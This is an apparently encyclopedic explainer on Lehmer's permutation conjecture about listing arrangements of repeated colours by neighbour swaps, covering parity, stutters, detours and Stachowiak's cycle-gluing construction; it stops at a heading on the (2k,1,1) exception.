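# Lehmer's 1965 problem: listing the arrangements of repeated colours by neighbour swaps

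## The question and the terms it is put in

Lehmer's permutation conjecture is a statement in combinatorics, the part of mathematics that counts and lists finite arrangements. It concerns a row of coloured objects, some of which have the same colour. Each step swaps two neighbours, and the aim is to go through every distinguishable arrangement without repeating any.

For many rows, such as two dancers in red and two in blue, no sequence of swaps achieves this. In 1965 the American mathematician Derrick Henry Lehmer conjectured that the dancers can always run through all their line-ups if they may sometimes step to a new line-up and come straight back. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician and computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, proved the conjecture in *A proof of Lehmer's permutation conjecture for neighbor-swap graphs* (2026), with central ideas from the AI model Claude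 Opus 5.5. The theorem holds for any number of dancers and any choice of outfits.

### Arrangements and swaps

An arrangement is one distinguishable ordering of the row. If we write each colour as a digit, 0110 is a row whose two outer dancers wear colour 0 and whose two inner dancers wear colour 1. If the two inner dancers trade places, the row looks the same, so the arrangement is still 0110.

The signature of a row lists how many dancers wear each colour. The row 0110 has signature (2,2), and a row with four dancers in one colour, two in a second and three in a third has signature (4,2,3). The order of the numbers does not matter, because renaming the colours does not change which swaps are possible. A colour is odd if an odd number of dancers wear it, so (4,2,3) has one odd colour, (2,2) has none, and (1,1,1) has three. The number of odd colours will matter more below than the number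 of dancers.

A short calculation gives the number of arrangements. If all n dancers were distinguishable there would be n! orderings, that is, n × (n−1) × … × 1. When k₀ of them wear colour 0, those k₀ dancers can trade places among themselves in k₀! ways that nobody can tell apart, and the same goes for every other colour. The number of arrangements is therefore

n! / (k₀! · k₁! · k₂! · …).

Signature (2,2) has 24/(2·2) = 6 arrangements. Six dancers in three colours, two of each, have 720/(2·2·2) = 90 arrangements, compared with 720 if all six had different colours. The nine dancers of signature (4,2,3) have 1,260.

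The neighbour-swap graph of a signature S, which Verhoeff writes as G(S), is a network with one point for each arrangement. A link joins two arrangements when a single swap of two adjacent dancers in different colours turns one into the other. Swapping two dancers in the same colour leaves the arrangement unchanged, so it gives no link. The number of links at an arrangement therefore equals the number of places where the colour changes along the row, which is one for 0011 and three for 0101. G(2,2,2) has 90 points and 180 links, so an arrangement there has four neighbours on average.

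A Hamiltonian path is a route along the links that visits every point of a network exactly once. If a further link leads from its last point back to its first, the closed route is a Hamiltonian cycle. Three dancers in different outfits have a cycle:

012 → 021 → 201 → 210 → 120 → 102 → 012.

Two dancers in one colour and one in another have only three arrangements, which neighbour swaps connect in a line, 001 – 010 – 100. This line is a Hamiltonian path, but it can't be closed into a cycle because no single swap turns 100 into 001. The dancers' original aim is to find a Hamiltonian path in the neighbour-swap graph. When all the dancers differ, such a path exists for any number of them, and people have known how to produce one since the seventeenth century, so the difficulty comes from repeated colours.

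### Four dancers in two colours

Signature (2,2) is small enough to set out completely.

| Arrangement | Arrangements one swap away |
|---|---|
| 0011 | 0101 |
| 0101 | 0011, 0110, 1001 |
| 0110 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1001 | 0101, 1010 |
| 1010 | 0110, 1001, 1100 |
| 1100 | 1010 |

Four of the six arrangements form a loop, 0101 → 0110 → 1010 → 1001 → 0101. The other two are attached at opposite corners of the loop, 0011 only to 0101 and 1100 only to 1010.

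There is no Hamiltonian cycle, since a cycle enters and leaves every point by different links and 0011 has only one. There is no Hamiltonian path either. Both 0011 and 1100 have only one link, so the path would have to start at one and finish at the other. It would then have to visit both 0110 and 1001 between 0101 and 1010. But 0110 and 1001 are each linked only to 0101 and 1010, so the path can visit only one of them.

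Lehmer's allowance repairs this. Go round the loop, and on reaching 0101 step out to 0011 and back; on reaching 1010 step out to 1100 and back:

0101 → 0011 → 0101 → 0110 → 1010 → 1100 → 1010 → 1001 → 0101.

This closed walk has eight steps, four for the loop and two for each excursion. A detour is an excursion from the route to an unvisited arrangement and straight back. Lehmer called it a "spur", and Verhoeff calls the point on the route the spur's base and the arrangement at the far end its tip. A Lehmer walk is a route that visits every arrangement and repeats only the points from which it makes detours.

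A Lehmer walk can repeat line-ups only in a limited way. If the dancers could repeat them freely, there would be nothing to prove, because neighbour swaps can turn any arrangement into any other. They can bring a dancer of the right colour to the left end, then fill the second place in the same way, and so on down the row. In a Lehmer walk, a detour goes out only one step, and the walk visits the detour's base only twice, so no point can be the base of two detours. Many networks have no such walk. One example is a centre point joined to four others by single links. A walk that starts at one of the outer points can reach a second and a third while passing through the centre twice, but reaching the fourth would require another visit to the centre. Lehmer's conjecture is that every neighbour-swap graph, however large, has a Lehmer walk.

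Whether the walk has to close up also affects the number of detours. The eight-step walk above needs two. If the dancers need not finish where they began, they can start at 0011 and make do with one:

0011 → 0101 → 0110 → 1010 → 1100 → 1010 → 1001.

A drawing by Verhoeff shows a larger closed walk for six dancers, two in each of three colours. The drawing accompanies *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The walk takes 96 steps, with a main loop through 84 of the 90 arrangements and six detours of two steps each to reach the other six.

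### What Lehmer asked in 1965

Lehmer (1905–1991) was a number theorist who worked with computing machines throughout a long career. Beebe (2024), who compiled a bibliography of some 600 works by and about Lehmer, lists among its keywords both a test for prime numbers that bears Lehmer's name and ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The conjecture comes from the computing side of that career. Lehmer published it in "Permutation by Adjacent Interchanges", on pages 36–46 of a part of the *American Mathematical Monthly* for February 1965 that was about computers and computing. (Verhoeff's 2026 bibliography has "Permutations" in the title and 26 as the first page, which can mislead anyone looking for the original.)

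That setting suggests why Lehmer wanted such lists. A program that must try every ordering of some objects needs a rule for getting from each ordering to the next. Finding good rules was an active research problem in early computing. Lehmer surveyed the known methods in 1960, and over about two decades researchers published more than thirty algorithms for the case in which all the objects differ.

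Dictionary order is the obvious rule, but it can change more places than necessary in a single step. For signature (2,2) it runs 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, and the step from 0110 to 1001 changes all four places. A neighbour swap changes two adjacent places, and no change of arrangement can alter fewer than two. Suppose a program is looking for the arrangement with the lowest total score, where each dancer's score depends on their colour and place in the row. After a neighbour swap only two terms of the total are different, so the program can correct the previous total instead of adding up all n terms again. For a long row, that saves nearly all the work. The same method works for any stored intermediate result that the program can reuse. In hardware, smaller changes between successive states also take less energy. Such lists are useful in cryptology, among other fields.

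A detour adds little work for such a program, which either computes one arrangement a second time or detects the repeat and skips it. Every step is still a neighbour swap. Lehmer called a route with detours an "imperfect" Hamiltonian path. In the 96-step walk for six dancers, six steps return to an arrangement that has already appeared in the middle of the tour, and the rule for the other steps is unaffected.

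Verhoeff points out that Lehmer's 1965 conjecture is only that some walk of this form exists. It fixes neither the tips of the detours nor the smallest number of them. (IO+ describes the detours as "predetermined", which fits the later versions of the problem better than Lehmer's.) This freedom makes the conjecture easier to satisfy, since any choice of tips will do, but harder to prove, because anyone attempting a proof must first guess which arrangements to leave off the main route. Even if six detours are known to be enough for six dancers in three colours, there are more than 600 million ways to pick the six tips from the 90 arrangements. Most of these choices are useless, and a proof needs a way of choosing tips that works for every signature.

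Lehmer had a procedure for building the paths, but it does not settle the question. Max Opperman programmed it for a graduation project at Eindhoven on the same conjecture, and reports in *Permutation generation by neighbor-swaps*, the notes accompanying the code, that it fails for rows of more than seven items.

### From Knuth's exercises to the stage

The problem reached a wider readership through Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, the standard multi-volume reference on algorithms. Knuth set it as Exercise 53 of section 7.2.1.3, in the volume of 2011, and rated it M46. The M marks the exercise as mathematical, and 46 is its difficulty on a scale that ends at 50. Knuth keeps the upper forties for research problems without a known solution. He rated another listing problem 48, which Sawada and Williams discuss in *A Hamilton Path for the Sigma-Tau Problem*. In that problem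 the objects all differ, and the permitted moves are rotating the whole row and swapping its first two members. The textbook writers Nijenhuis and Wilf posed it in 1975, and it remained unsolved for about forty years. Verhoeff cites Lehmer's problem, with the rating M46, from a digital release of Knuth's volume dated July 2026, about two months before the proof.

According to *Lehmer's theorem on the move*, an article in the Eindhoven university news site Cursor, Verhoeff came to the subject at the opening ceremony of the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad in Germany, on seeing a row of participants standing on the platform. "Permuting a row of people is almost a dance already," Verhoeff told Cursor. In *Combinatorial Choreography*, presented at a 2012 conference on mathematics and the arts, Verhoeff (2012) offered a workshop in which people act out combinatorial structures with their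 bodies. In the first example, a simple one, three people stand side by side and go through all six of their orders in five swaps of neighbours.

A choreographer with three distinct dancers can make a perfect dance. But when several dancers in a line wear the same colour, the audience sees colours and not individuals, and the number of distinguishable pictures drops from n! to the smaller count given above. A dance that shows each picture once is then a Hamiltonian path in the neighbour-swap graph of the costumes, and for some costumes, such as two red and two blue, no such path exists. Verhoeff arrived at Lehmer's question this way. IO+ reports that Verhoeff also came up with the name "Lehmer's permutation conjecture".

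In early 2019 Verhoeff and the choreographer Roos van Berkel turned the problem into *Lehmer's Dance*, a lecture performance with six dancers, for an audience of 750 at the Dutch National Mathematics Days in Veldhoven. Van Berkel told Cursor that the mathematical rules determine what has to happen at each step but leave direction, distance and timing free, and that people, objects or musical tones can trade places. However it is choreographed, a detour on stage consists of two neighbours in different colours trading places and then trading back on the next step.

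## Why some arrangements can only be reached by a detour

For two dancers in red and two in blue, we could rule out a Hamiltonian path by checking all six arrangements. Six dancers, two in each of three colours, have 90 arrangements, and checking them all wouldn't help us with the next signature. Counting the even and odd arrangements works for every signature, and it also gives the number of detours a walk needs.

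### Even and odd arrangements

An inversion is a pair of dancers, not necessarily neighbours, in which the one on the left wears the higher-numbered colour. In 1010, the first 1 is to the left of two 0s and the second 1 is to the left of one, so there are three inversions. Two dancers in the same colour never form an inversion.

When two neighbours in different colours swap places, their pair either becomes an inversion or stops being one. Every other pair keeps its order, because no third dancer stands between the two who move. Each swap therefore changes the number of inversions by exactly one. Knuth illustrates this for four distinct items in an excerpt on InformIT. The 24 orderings are the corners of a solid with eight hexagonal and six square faces, and starting from 1234 at the top, each step down an edge adds one inversion.

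An arrangement is even if its number of inversions is even, and odd otherwise. Each swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or vice versa, so every route through the neighbour-swap graph alternates between the two kinds. A Hamiltonian cycle can therefore exist only if there are equally many of both. A Hamiltonian path can start and finish on the same kind, so it can exist only if the two numbers differ by at most one.

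Signature (2,2) fails this test. The arrangements 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100 have 0, 2, 2 and 4 inversions, while 0101 and 1010 have 1 and 3. A path through all four even arrangements would need at least three odd ones between them, but there are only two.

### Dominoes and stutters

We can find the surplus of even arrangements for any signature by first numbering the positions in the row from 0 and cutting the row into the pairs (0,1), (2,3) and so on. Verhoeff calls these pairs dominoes. If the row has odd length, the last position stands alone. A domino is a double if its two dancers wear the same colour and mixed otherwise. For example, 012210 is cut into 01|22|10, which has a double between two mixed dominoes. A stutter is an arrangement in which every domino is a double, such as 001122 or, with a single dancer at the end, 22001.

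Every arrangement that is not a stutter has a leftmost mixed domino. Swapping the two dancers in that domino turns 00|12|21, for example, into 00|21|21. This is a neighbour swap, so it turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse. The dominoes further left are still doubles and the swapped domino is still mixed, so it remains the leftmost mixed domino, and swapping its dancers again restores the original arrangement. The non-stutters therefore form pairs of one even and one odd arrangement, so exactly half of them are even.

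The stutters have no partners, and all of them are even. To see this, take two doubles in different colours. There are four ways to choose one dancer from each, and these four pairs are all inversions or none of them is, depending on which double stands on the left. A double and a single dancer at the end contribute two inversions or none. The total is a sum of even numbers. Hence, for every signature,

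(number of even arrangements) − (number of odd arrangements) = (number of stutters).

For (2,2), the rule pairs 0101 with 1001 and 0110 with 1010. It leaves the stutters 0011 and 1100 unpaired, and these are the two arrangements that the walk for four dancers reached by detours.

According to Verhoeff, the pairing goes back to Ruskey's *Generating Linear Extensions of Posets by Transpositions* (1992), which studies a more general listing problem. Items must stand in a line under rules of the form "a comes before b", and each step from one permitted line-up to the next may swap any two items, adjacent or not. Coloured rows fit this description if we number the dancers in each colour from left to right and require them to stay in numerical order. The rules then form one separate chain per colour, and for rules of this shape Ruskey found a necessary and sufficient condition for a list to exist.

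### How large the surplus is

We can count the stutters of a signature by replacing each pair with one entry, so that 001122 becomes 012, and dropping the unpaired entry at the end if there is one. This loses no information, because the dropped entry must be the colour with an odd count. The stutters therefore correspond one to one with the arrangements of the signature we get by halving each count and rounding down. If two or more colours have odd counts, however, there are no stutters, because each of those colours would need an unpaired place and the row has at most one.

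Write mᵢ for half of kᵢ, rounded down, and m for the sum of the mᵢ. The surplus of even arrangements is

m! / (m₀! · m₁! · m₂! · …) if at most one colour is odd, and 0 otherwise.

Signature (2,1,2) is a good check because its 30 arrangements can be sorted by hand. The numbers of arrangements with 0, 1, 2, … , 8 inversions are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, so 16 arrangements are even and 14 are odd. The halved signature (1,0,1) has two arrangements, which give the two stutters 00221 and 22001. For (2,2,2) the halved signature is (1,1,1), so there are six stutters: 001122, 002211, 110022, 112200, 220011 and 221100.

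| Signature | Arrangements | Even | Odd | Stutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,3) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (2,1,2) | 30 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| (2,2,2) | 90 | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| (4,2,3) | 1,260 | 636 | 624 | 12 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 2,520 | 1,272 | 1,248 | 24 |

Stutters make up a third of the arrangements for (2,2), one in 15 for (2,2,2), and one in 105 for both of the larger signatures at the bottom of the table. But a surplus of two is enough to rule out a Hamiltonian path. When at most one colour has an odd number of wearers, the surplus is below two only if at most one colour has two or more wearers. Then either all the dancers wear one colour, or an even number wear one colour and a single dancer wears another. In the second case the neighbour-swap graph is a line, as for 001, so it has a Hamiltonian path.

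The formula is older than Ruskey's paper of 1992. Ko (1986), in *Generation of Permutations of Multisets*, a master's thesis that Ruskey supervised at the University of Victoria, proved it by removing the dancer at the left end. Let D(S) stand for the surplus of signature S. A leftmost dancer in colour i forms an inversion with every dancer in a lower-numbered colour, wherever those dancers stand. Their number is σᵢ = k₀ + k₁ + … + kᵢ₋₁. Removing the dancer therefore reverses even and odd if σᵢ is odd and preserves them if it is even, so

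D(S) = the sum, over all colours i in the row, of (−1)^σᵢ · D(S with one dancer of colour i fewer).

For (2,2,2) every σᵢ is even, and the three terms are the surpluses of (1,2,2), (2,1,2) and (2,2,1), which add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If exactly two colours are odd, only the terms for removing a dancer in an odd colour can be nonzero, and they cancel because they have the same size and opposite signs. If more than two colours are odd, at least two remain odd whichever dancer leaves, so every term is zero.

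For two colours, Ko also describes a derivation by Peter Eades, Michael Hickey and Ronald Read that takes only a few lines. Give each row of 0s and 1s a score by adding up the positions of its 1s, counted from 1. A neighbour swap changes the score by one, so the score can take over the role of the inversions. Now multiply out

(1 + xy)(1 + xy²)(1 + xy³) … (1 + xyⁿ).

Choosing the term xyⁱ from a factor corresponds to putting a 1 in position i, so the coefficient of xᵏyᴺ is the number of rows with k 1s and score N. Setting y = −1 makes each row count as +1 or −1 according to its score. If n = 2m, the factors alternate between 1 − x and 1 + x, and the whole product shrinks to (1 − x²)ᵐ. It has no odd powers of x, so the surplus is zero if both colours are odd. If both are even, its size is the number of ways to choose k/2 things from m, which agrees with the formula for the halved signature.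 For (2,2) the product is (1 − x²)², in which x² has the coefficient −2. (The sign is negative because the score of 0011 is odd.)

The surplus is easy to compute for coloured rows. For line-ups under arbitrary "a before b" rules, Stachowiak (1997) proved in *Finding parity difference by involutions* that computing it is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

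### The smallest number of detours

If we delete the tips of the detours from a closed Lehmer walk that visits every arrangement, the remaining loop alternates between even and odd arrangements, so it contains equally many of each. The deleted tips must therefore account for the whole surplus of even arrangements, which means that if the signature has s stutters, there are s more even tips than odd ones. A closed walk therefore needs at least s detours, and if it makes exactly s, all of its tips are even.

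An open walk can use one fewer detour than a closed walk, because its main route can start and finish at even arrangements and so contain one more even arrangement than odd ones. This leaves a surplus of s − 1 for the tips. In the four-dancer example s is 2, so the closed walk with two detours and the open walk with one both have as few detours as possible.

These bounds narrow the search for tips. For six dancers in three colours, a closed walk with six detours needs six even tips. There are 48 even arrangements, which leaves about 12 million of the more than 600 million choices of six tips, but the count does not determine which of them work.

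### Using the stutters as tips

In 2017 Verhoeff proposed using the stutters as the tips. There are exactly as many stutters as the minimum number of tips in a closed walk, and a stutter is easy to recognise by reading the row two places at a time. The proposal would fail if a stutter had only other stutters as neighbours, because no detour from the main route could reach it. It would also fail if two stutters had to share a base, which a Lehmer walk does not allow.

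Any stutter with at least two colours can be turned into a non-stutter by one neighbour swap. A stutter consists of same-coloured pairs, followed by a single item if the length is odd, so the colour can change only between two pairs or between the last pair and the single item. Swapping the two items on either side of a colour change splits a pair. For example, 00|11 becomes 01|01, and 00|1 becomes 01|0.

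Sharing a base is impossible because two different stutters are always at least four swaps apart. We can prove this by numbering the dancers in each colour from left to right, as before. Swapping two neighbours in different colours never changes the order within a colour, so the numbers stay correct, and it reverses the order of exactly one pair of dancers. Getting from one arrangement to another therefore takes at least as many swaps as there are pairs of dancers whose order differs between the two.

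In every stutter of a given signature, dancers 1 and 2 of a colour form one double, dancers 3 and 4 form another, and so on. The single dancer at the end, if there is one, is always the last of the odd colour. Two different stutters thus contain the same doubles in different orders, and some double must stand to the left of another in one stutter and to its right in the other. All four pairs with one dancer from each of these doubles have then reversed their order, which takes at least four swaps. In the smallest case four are also enough:

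0011 → 0101 → 0110 → 1010 → 1100.

If two stutters had a neighbour in common, they would be only two swaps apart. So no arrangement is next to two stutters.

The non-stutter graph N(S) is the neighbour-swap graph with the stutters deleted. Verhoeff's 2017 reduction turns any Hamiltonian path or cycle of N(S) into a Lehmer walk. We choose a non-stutter next to each stutter, then follow the path or cycle, stepping out to the stutter and back when we reach its chosen non-stutter. The walk visits every stutter once, no two detours start from the same non-stutter, and every non-stutter that was not chosen appears once.

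Verhoeff gives a Hamiltonian cycle of N(2,2,2) that shows the reduction at work. It consists of a list of 28 arrangements, which the dancers go through three times. The second time, every 0 becomes a 1, every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 0, and the third time the colours move on once more in the same way. With the detours included, the dance begins

001212 → 001122 → 001212 → 002112 → 002121 → 002211 → 002121 → 001221 → …

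The second and sixth arrangements in this line are stutters. The list of 28 ends at 121020, and one more swap gives 112020, which is the first arrangement with its colours renamed. Each round takes 28 steps along the cycle and four more for its two detours, so three rounds take 84 + 2 × 6 = 96 steps.

For signature (4,2,3) the same calculation gives 1,248 + 2 × 12 = 1,272 steps. Verhoeff drew that walk as a braid with one crossing per swap. The braid runs across the top of each page in a decorated edition of the 2026 paper.

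If there is at least one stutter, a Hamiltonian cycle of N(S) also gives an open walk with the smallest possible number of detours. The walk starts at a stutter, steps to a neighbouring non-stutter, and follows the cycle once round from there, stopping just before it would close. Only the other stutters then need detours. For example, six dancers in three colours can start at 001122, enter the cycle at 001212, and finish in 94 steps with five detours.

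### The reformulated conjecture

Verhoeff replaced Lehmer's conjecture with a more definite one about the non-stutter graph:

For every signature S with at least two colours, N(S) has a Hamiltonian cycle, unless

- S has exactly two colours and at least one of them is odd, or
- S is (2k,1,1) for some k ≥ 1, in any order.

In both exceptional families N(S) has a Hamiltonian path but no Hamiltonian cycle. For two colours, this is because some non-stutter has fewer than two links to other non-stutters, and for (2k,1,1) it is because two halves of the graph have too few links between them. The reduction needs only a path, so the reformulated conjecture and the paths for the exceptions together imply Lehmer's conjecture. The converse does not follow, because a Lehmer walk with other tips might still exist even if N(S) had no Hamiltonian path for some signature.

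The new version's conclusion is also stronger, because every signature outside the exceptional families would have a closed walk with the fewest possible detours.

Deleting the stutters removes the imbalance between even and odd arrangements, but that alone does not guarantee a cycle. Signature (2,1,1) has six even and six odd arrangements and no stutters, yet it belongs to the second exceptional family. A proof therefore has to construct the cycles, and the graph they must cover depends on the number of odd colours. With two or more odd colours, N(S) is the whole neighbour-swap graph, and the listing needs no detours. With one odd colour or none, the cycle has to pass through every non-stutter while avoiding all the stutters.

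## Rows in which two or more colours are worn an odd number of times

A row with two or more odd colours has no stutters, so it has equally many even and odd arrangements. These equal numbers do not force a detour, but they do not guarantee a route without one either. Seventeenth-century bell ringers knew such a route for rows in which all the colours differ. Eades, Hickey and Read found one for two odd colours in 1984, and Grzegorz Stachowiak showed in 1992 that all the remaining rows have one.

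### All colours different

Change ringers ring a set of bells in one order after another and try not to repeat any. A heavy bell can't shift its timing by much, so from one round to the next it either keeps its place or trades with a neighbour. In the ringers' "plain changes", exactly one pair of neighbours trades places each time. Haythorpe and Johnson (2019), in *Change ringing and Hamiltonian cycles*, study versions in which the ringing method restricts the sequences much more. For one of them, bobs-only Erin Triples, nobody knew in 2019 whether a complete sequence exists.

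Plain changes build the list for n dancers from the list for n − 1. The new dancer starts at the right end of the first row in the shorter list and moves left one place at a time to the left end. The new dancer stays there while the others make the next swap in the shorter list, then moves back to the right end. The others make another swap, and the process continues in this way. For three dancers, the shorter list is 01, 10, and the new dancer is 2.

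| Order of dancers 0 and 1 | Dancer 2 moves | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | right to left | 012, 021, 201 |
| 10 | left to right | 210, 120, 102 |

This visits every arrangement once, because the newcomer stands once in each of the n places for every order of the others. Each step is a neighbour swap, even between two sweeps, because the newcomer is then at an end of the row and doesn't stand between the two who trade places. With four dancers the list starts 0123, 0132, 0312, 3012, and after the swap of 1 and 2 it continues 3021, 0321, 0231, 0213.

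With three or more dancers, the list closes into a cycle. The newcomer makes (n−1)! sweeps, an even number, and so finishes at the right end, where they started. The others are then in the last row of their own list, and one swap takes them back to its first row, as 10 goes back to 01.

Trotter and Johnson published the method for computers in 1962 and 1963, and it is now named after them and Hugo Steinhaus. A program can run it without storing the shorter list. Every dancer starts facing left, and a dancer can move if the neighbour they face has a lower number. At each step, the highest-numbered dancer who can move swaps places with that neighbour, then every dancer with a higher number than the one who moved turns round. With three dancers numbered 0, 1 and 2, dancer 2 moves left twice, dancer 1 moves left once and dancer 2 turns round, then dancer 2 moves right twice. The list is complete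 when nobody can move.

When all the dancers wear different colours, neighbour swaps are only one of many sets of swaps that give a complete list. Gregor, Merino and Mütze (2021), in *Star transposition Gray codes for multiset permutations*, recall a theorem from the 1970s about allowing swaps only between chosen pairs of places. For such rows, a complete list exists if the chosen pairs connect all the places without forming a loop.

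The sweep doesn't work when colours repeat, because the arrangement stays the same when a newcomer passes a dancer in the same colour, and the list then repeats itself. All the dancers in one colour have to enter the row together, and instead of a single sweep we need a route through all the ways of mixing them with the others. When the row has only two colours, finding this route is already the whole problem.

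### Two odd colours and no others

When there are two colours, the rows 0…01…1 and 1…10…0 each have only one link, because the colour changes at only one place. As with 0011 and 1100 in the four-dancer example, there can therefore be no Hamiltonian cycle, and any Hamiltonian path must start at one of these rows and finish at the other.

Eades, Hickey and Read proved that such a path exists whenever both colours are odd. Hough and Ruskey, in *An Efficient Implementation of the Eades, Hickey, Read Adjacent Interchange Combination Generation*, report that Buck and Wiedemann, and separately Ruskey, proved it independently. All three proofs divide the graph into parts, each in a different way.

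The proof by Eades, Hickey and Read groups the arrangements by their first two places. The path starts at 1…10…0 and goes through all arrangements beginning with 11, then those beginning with 10 or 01, then those beginning with 00. After 11 or 00, the rest of the row still has two odd colours, so a shorter path of the same kind goes through all its arrangements. After 10 or 01, the rest has two even colours, and the surplus of even arrangements usually rules out such a path.

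The front pair removes this difficulty. Since it can stand as 10 or as 01, the graph contains two copies of the network for the rest of the row, and swapping the front pair leads from any point in one copy to the same point in the other. In each copy the proof picks out a "comb", a path called the spine with side paths called teeth. The route follows both spines together. At each tooth, it goes out along the tooth in one copy, swaps the front pair, and comes back along the same tooth in the other copy. It can therefore return along the tooth without repeating any arrangement, which it could not do within a single copy.

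For three dancers in each colour, the path has 20 arrangements:

- beginning with 11: 111000, 110100, 110010, 110001
- beginning with 10 or 01: 101001, 100101, 100011, 010011, 010101, 011001, 011010, 011100, 101100, 101010, 100110, 010110
- beginning with 00: 001110, 001101, 001011, 000111

In the middle group, the last four places run through the six arrangements of signature (2,2), each twice. The teeth of the comb are 0011 and 1100, the two stutters that four dancers could reach only by detours. Here the path reaches 0011 by going from 100101 to 100011, then changes copies to 010011 and returns to the spine at 010101.

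Carkeet and Eades wrote a first program based on this proof, but it needed storage that grew exponentially with the length of the row. Eades, Hickey and Read had asked whether storage proportional to the length would be enough. Hough and Ruskey showed that it is, with a program that calls its main procedure fewer than 1.5 times per arrangement on average.

When each of the two odd colours has at least three dancers, only the two end arrangements prevent a Hamiltonian cycle. *On a long cycle in the graph of all linear extensions* (1995) shows that deleting them leaves a graph that has one. For signature (3,3), that cycle has 18 arrangements.

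### Gluing two cycles together

A third colour removes the two dead ends, since one of its dancers can stand between or beside the others. Stachowiak built cycles for such rows by joining smaller ones. Verhoeff credits this method to Stachowiak and uses it throughout the 2026 proof. It needs two cycles that share no points, one containing a link a–b and the other a link c–d, in a graph that also has links a–c and b–d. Replacing a–b and c–d with a–c and b–d glues the two cycles into one.

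Four different dancers give a small example. The arrangements that end in 3 form a cycle of six, and so do those that end in 2:

0123 → 0213 → 2013 → 2103 → 1203 → 1023 → 0123

0132 → 0312 → 3012 → 3102 → 1302 → 1032 → 0132

The first cycle contains the link between 1023 and 0123, and the second the link between 1032 and 0132. Swapping the last two dancers takes 1023 to 1032 and 0123 to 0132, so the two links are parallel. Exchanging them for the crossing links produces one cycle of twelve:

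0123 → 0213 → 2013 → 2103 → 1203 → 1023 → 1032 → 1302 → 3102 → 3012 → 0312 → 0132 → 0123.

The general case works in the same way. Removing a–b turns the first cycle into a path from a to b that still visits all its points, and removing c–d turns the second into a path from c to d. The crossing links join the two paths at both ends into one cycle. We can glue again as long as the links we need to remove are still there. In this example, two more gluings, at 0213–2013 and 2103–1203, bring in the arrangements that end in 1 and in 0 and complete a cycle of all 24.

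Parallel links in the graph are usually easy to find, but each of them must lie on the cycle we already have, and a theorem that only proves a cycle exists doesn't identify which links it uses. One way to solve this is to find a point with only two links inside its own part of the graph, since any Hamiltonian cycle of that part must use both. Stachowiak's construction has such points exactly where they are needed.

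### Adding colours to a base

Stachowiak's *Hamilton Paths in Graphs of Linear Extensions for Unions of Posets* (1992) uses the same setting as Ruskey's study of line-ups under "a comes before b" rules. A set of such rules is a partial order, or poset, and a line-up that obeys them all is a linear extension. Each colour is again a chain of numbered dancers, and an arrangement is one way of interleaving the chains. Ruskey refers readers to Stachowiak for results on adjacent swaps.

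For coloured rows, Stachowiak's main theorem is that the neighbour-swap graph has a Hamiltonian path exactly when at least two colours are odd (worn an odd number of times) or the graph is a line. If at least two colours are odd and there are three or more colours in all, the graph also has a Hamiltonian cycle, unless the signature is (2k,1,1).

The condition on odd colours arises because only neighbours may swap. Gregor and colleagues study rows in which each step swaps the first dancer with any later dancer in another colour. With those swaps, no cycle exists if one colour has more dancers than all the others combined. Six dancers, two in each of three colours, have no odd colour and need detours with neighbour swaps, but Shen and Williams found a cycle for them using swaps with the first dancer.

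Stachowiak constructs the cycles by starting with a base of a few colours and adding the other colours one at a time. Opperman's program, *Source code for core.stachowiak*, follows the paper lemma by lemma. The base must have more than two dancers, an even number of arrangements and a Hamiltonian path. Two odd colours form a suitable base unless each has only one dancer. The 1984 theorem guarantees the path, and the number of arrangements is even because there is no surplus.

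We pair the base arrangements in path order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The two members of a pair differ by one neighbour swap. For each pair, we insert the dancers in the new colour into both members in every possible way, which gives one piece of the larger graph. Every arrangement of the larger row belongs to exactly one piece, which we find by ignoring the dancers in the new colour.

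Signature (3,1,1) shows the procedure in full. The base is (3,1), with the path 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000, and the new colour has a single dancer, 2. For the pair 0001 and 0010, we move the 2 through the first arrangement from left to right, swap the base pair, and bring the 2 back through the second:

20001 → 02001 → 00201 → 00021 → 00012 → 00102 → 00120 → 00210 → 02010 → 20010 → 20001.

The pair 0100 and 1000 gives another cycle of ten:

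20100 → 02100 → 01200 → 01020 → 01002 → 10002 → 10020 → 10200 → 12000 → 21000 → 20100.

The first cycle contains the link 20010–02010, and the second contains the parallel link 20100–02100. Replacing these two links with 20010–20100 and 02010–02100 joins the cycles into a Hamiltonian cycle of all 20 arrangements.

Finding a cycle inside each piece is harder if the new colour has several dancers, and the paper does it in stages in Lemmas 7, 8 and 9. Within a piece, only two neighbouring base dancers may change their order. Lemma 7 covers arrangements in which these two occupy the first two places of the row, so that the new dancers mix only with the others behind them. In Lemma 8 the two still come before the other base dancers, but new dancers may stand in front of them or between them. Lemma 9 allows any number of base dancers before the pair. Its proof groups the arrangements by how many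 new dancers stand to the left of the first base dancer, removes that dancer, and joins the cycles from the smaller cases. Every piece therefore has a Hamiltonian cycle, provided the base has at least one dancer besides the two who swap.

We use Lemma 10 to join neighbouring pieces. Consider an arrangement with all the new dancers at the left end, followed by the base dancers. It has only two links inside its piece. One swaps the base pair, and the other swaps the last new dancer with the first base dancer. Every Hamiltonian cycle of the piece must use both. The next piece has a link corresponding to the second one, and the two are parallel if the swap that leads from one piece to the next doesn't involve the first base dancer. If it does, we put the new dancers at the right end and use the last base dancer instead. With three or more dancers in the base, a swap of neighbours can't involve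 both the first and the last, so at least one end works.

Adding one colour to the base gives a larger row that has a Hamiltonian cycle. This row still has at least two odd colours, so it again has an even number of arrangements and can serve as the base for the next colour. Lemma 11 covers this step for every further colour, odd or even.

Only rows in which every odd colour has a single dancer still need a base. If there are three or more of these single dancers, they form the base, and plain changes give the path. If there are two, the base consists of these two and one of the even colours, so it has signature (2k,1,1). The next paragraphs show that this signature has a Hamiltonian path, which is enough for a base. For example, the construction for signature (2,2,1,1) starts from the 12 arrangements of (2,1,1). They form six pairs, each pair gives a piece of 30 arrangements, and five gluings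 join the pieces into a cycle of all 180.

### The exception (2k,1,1)

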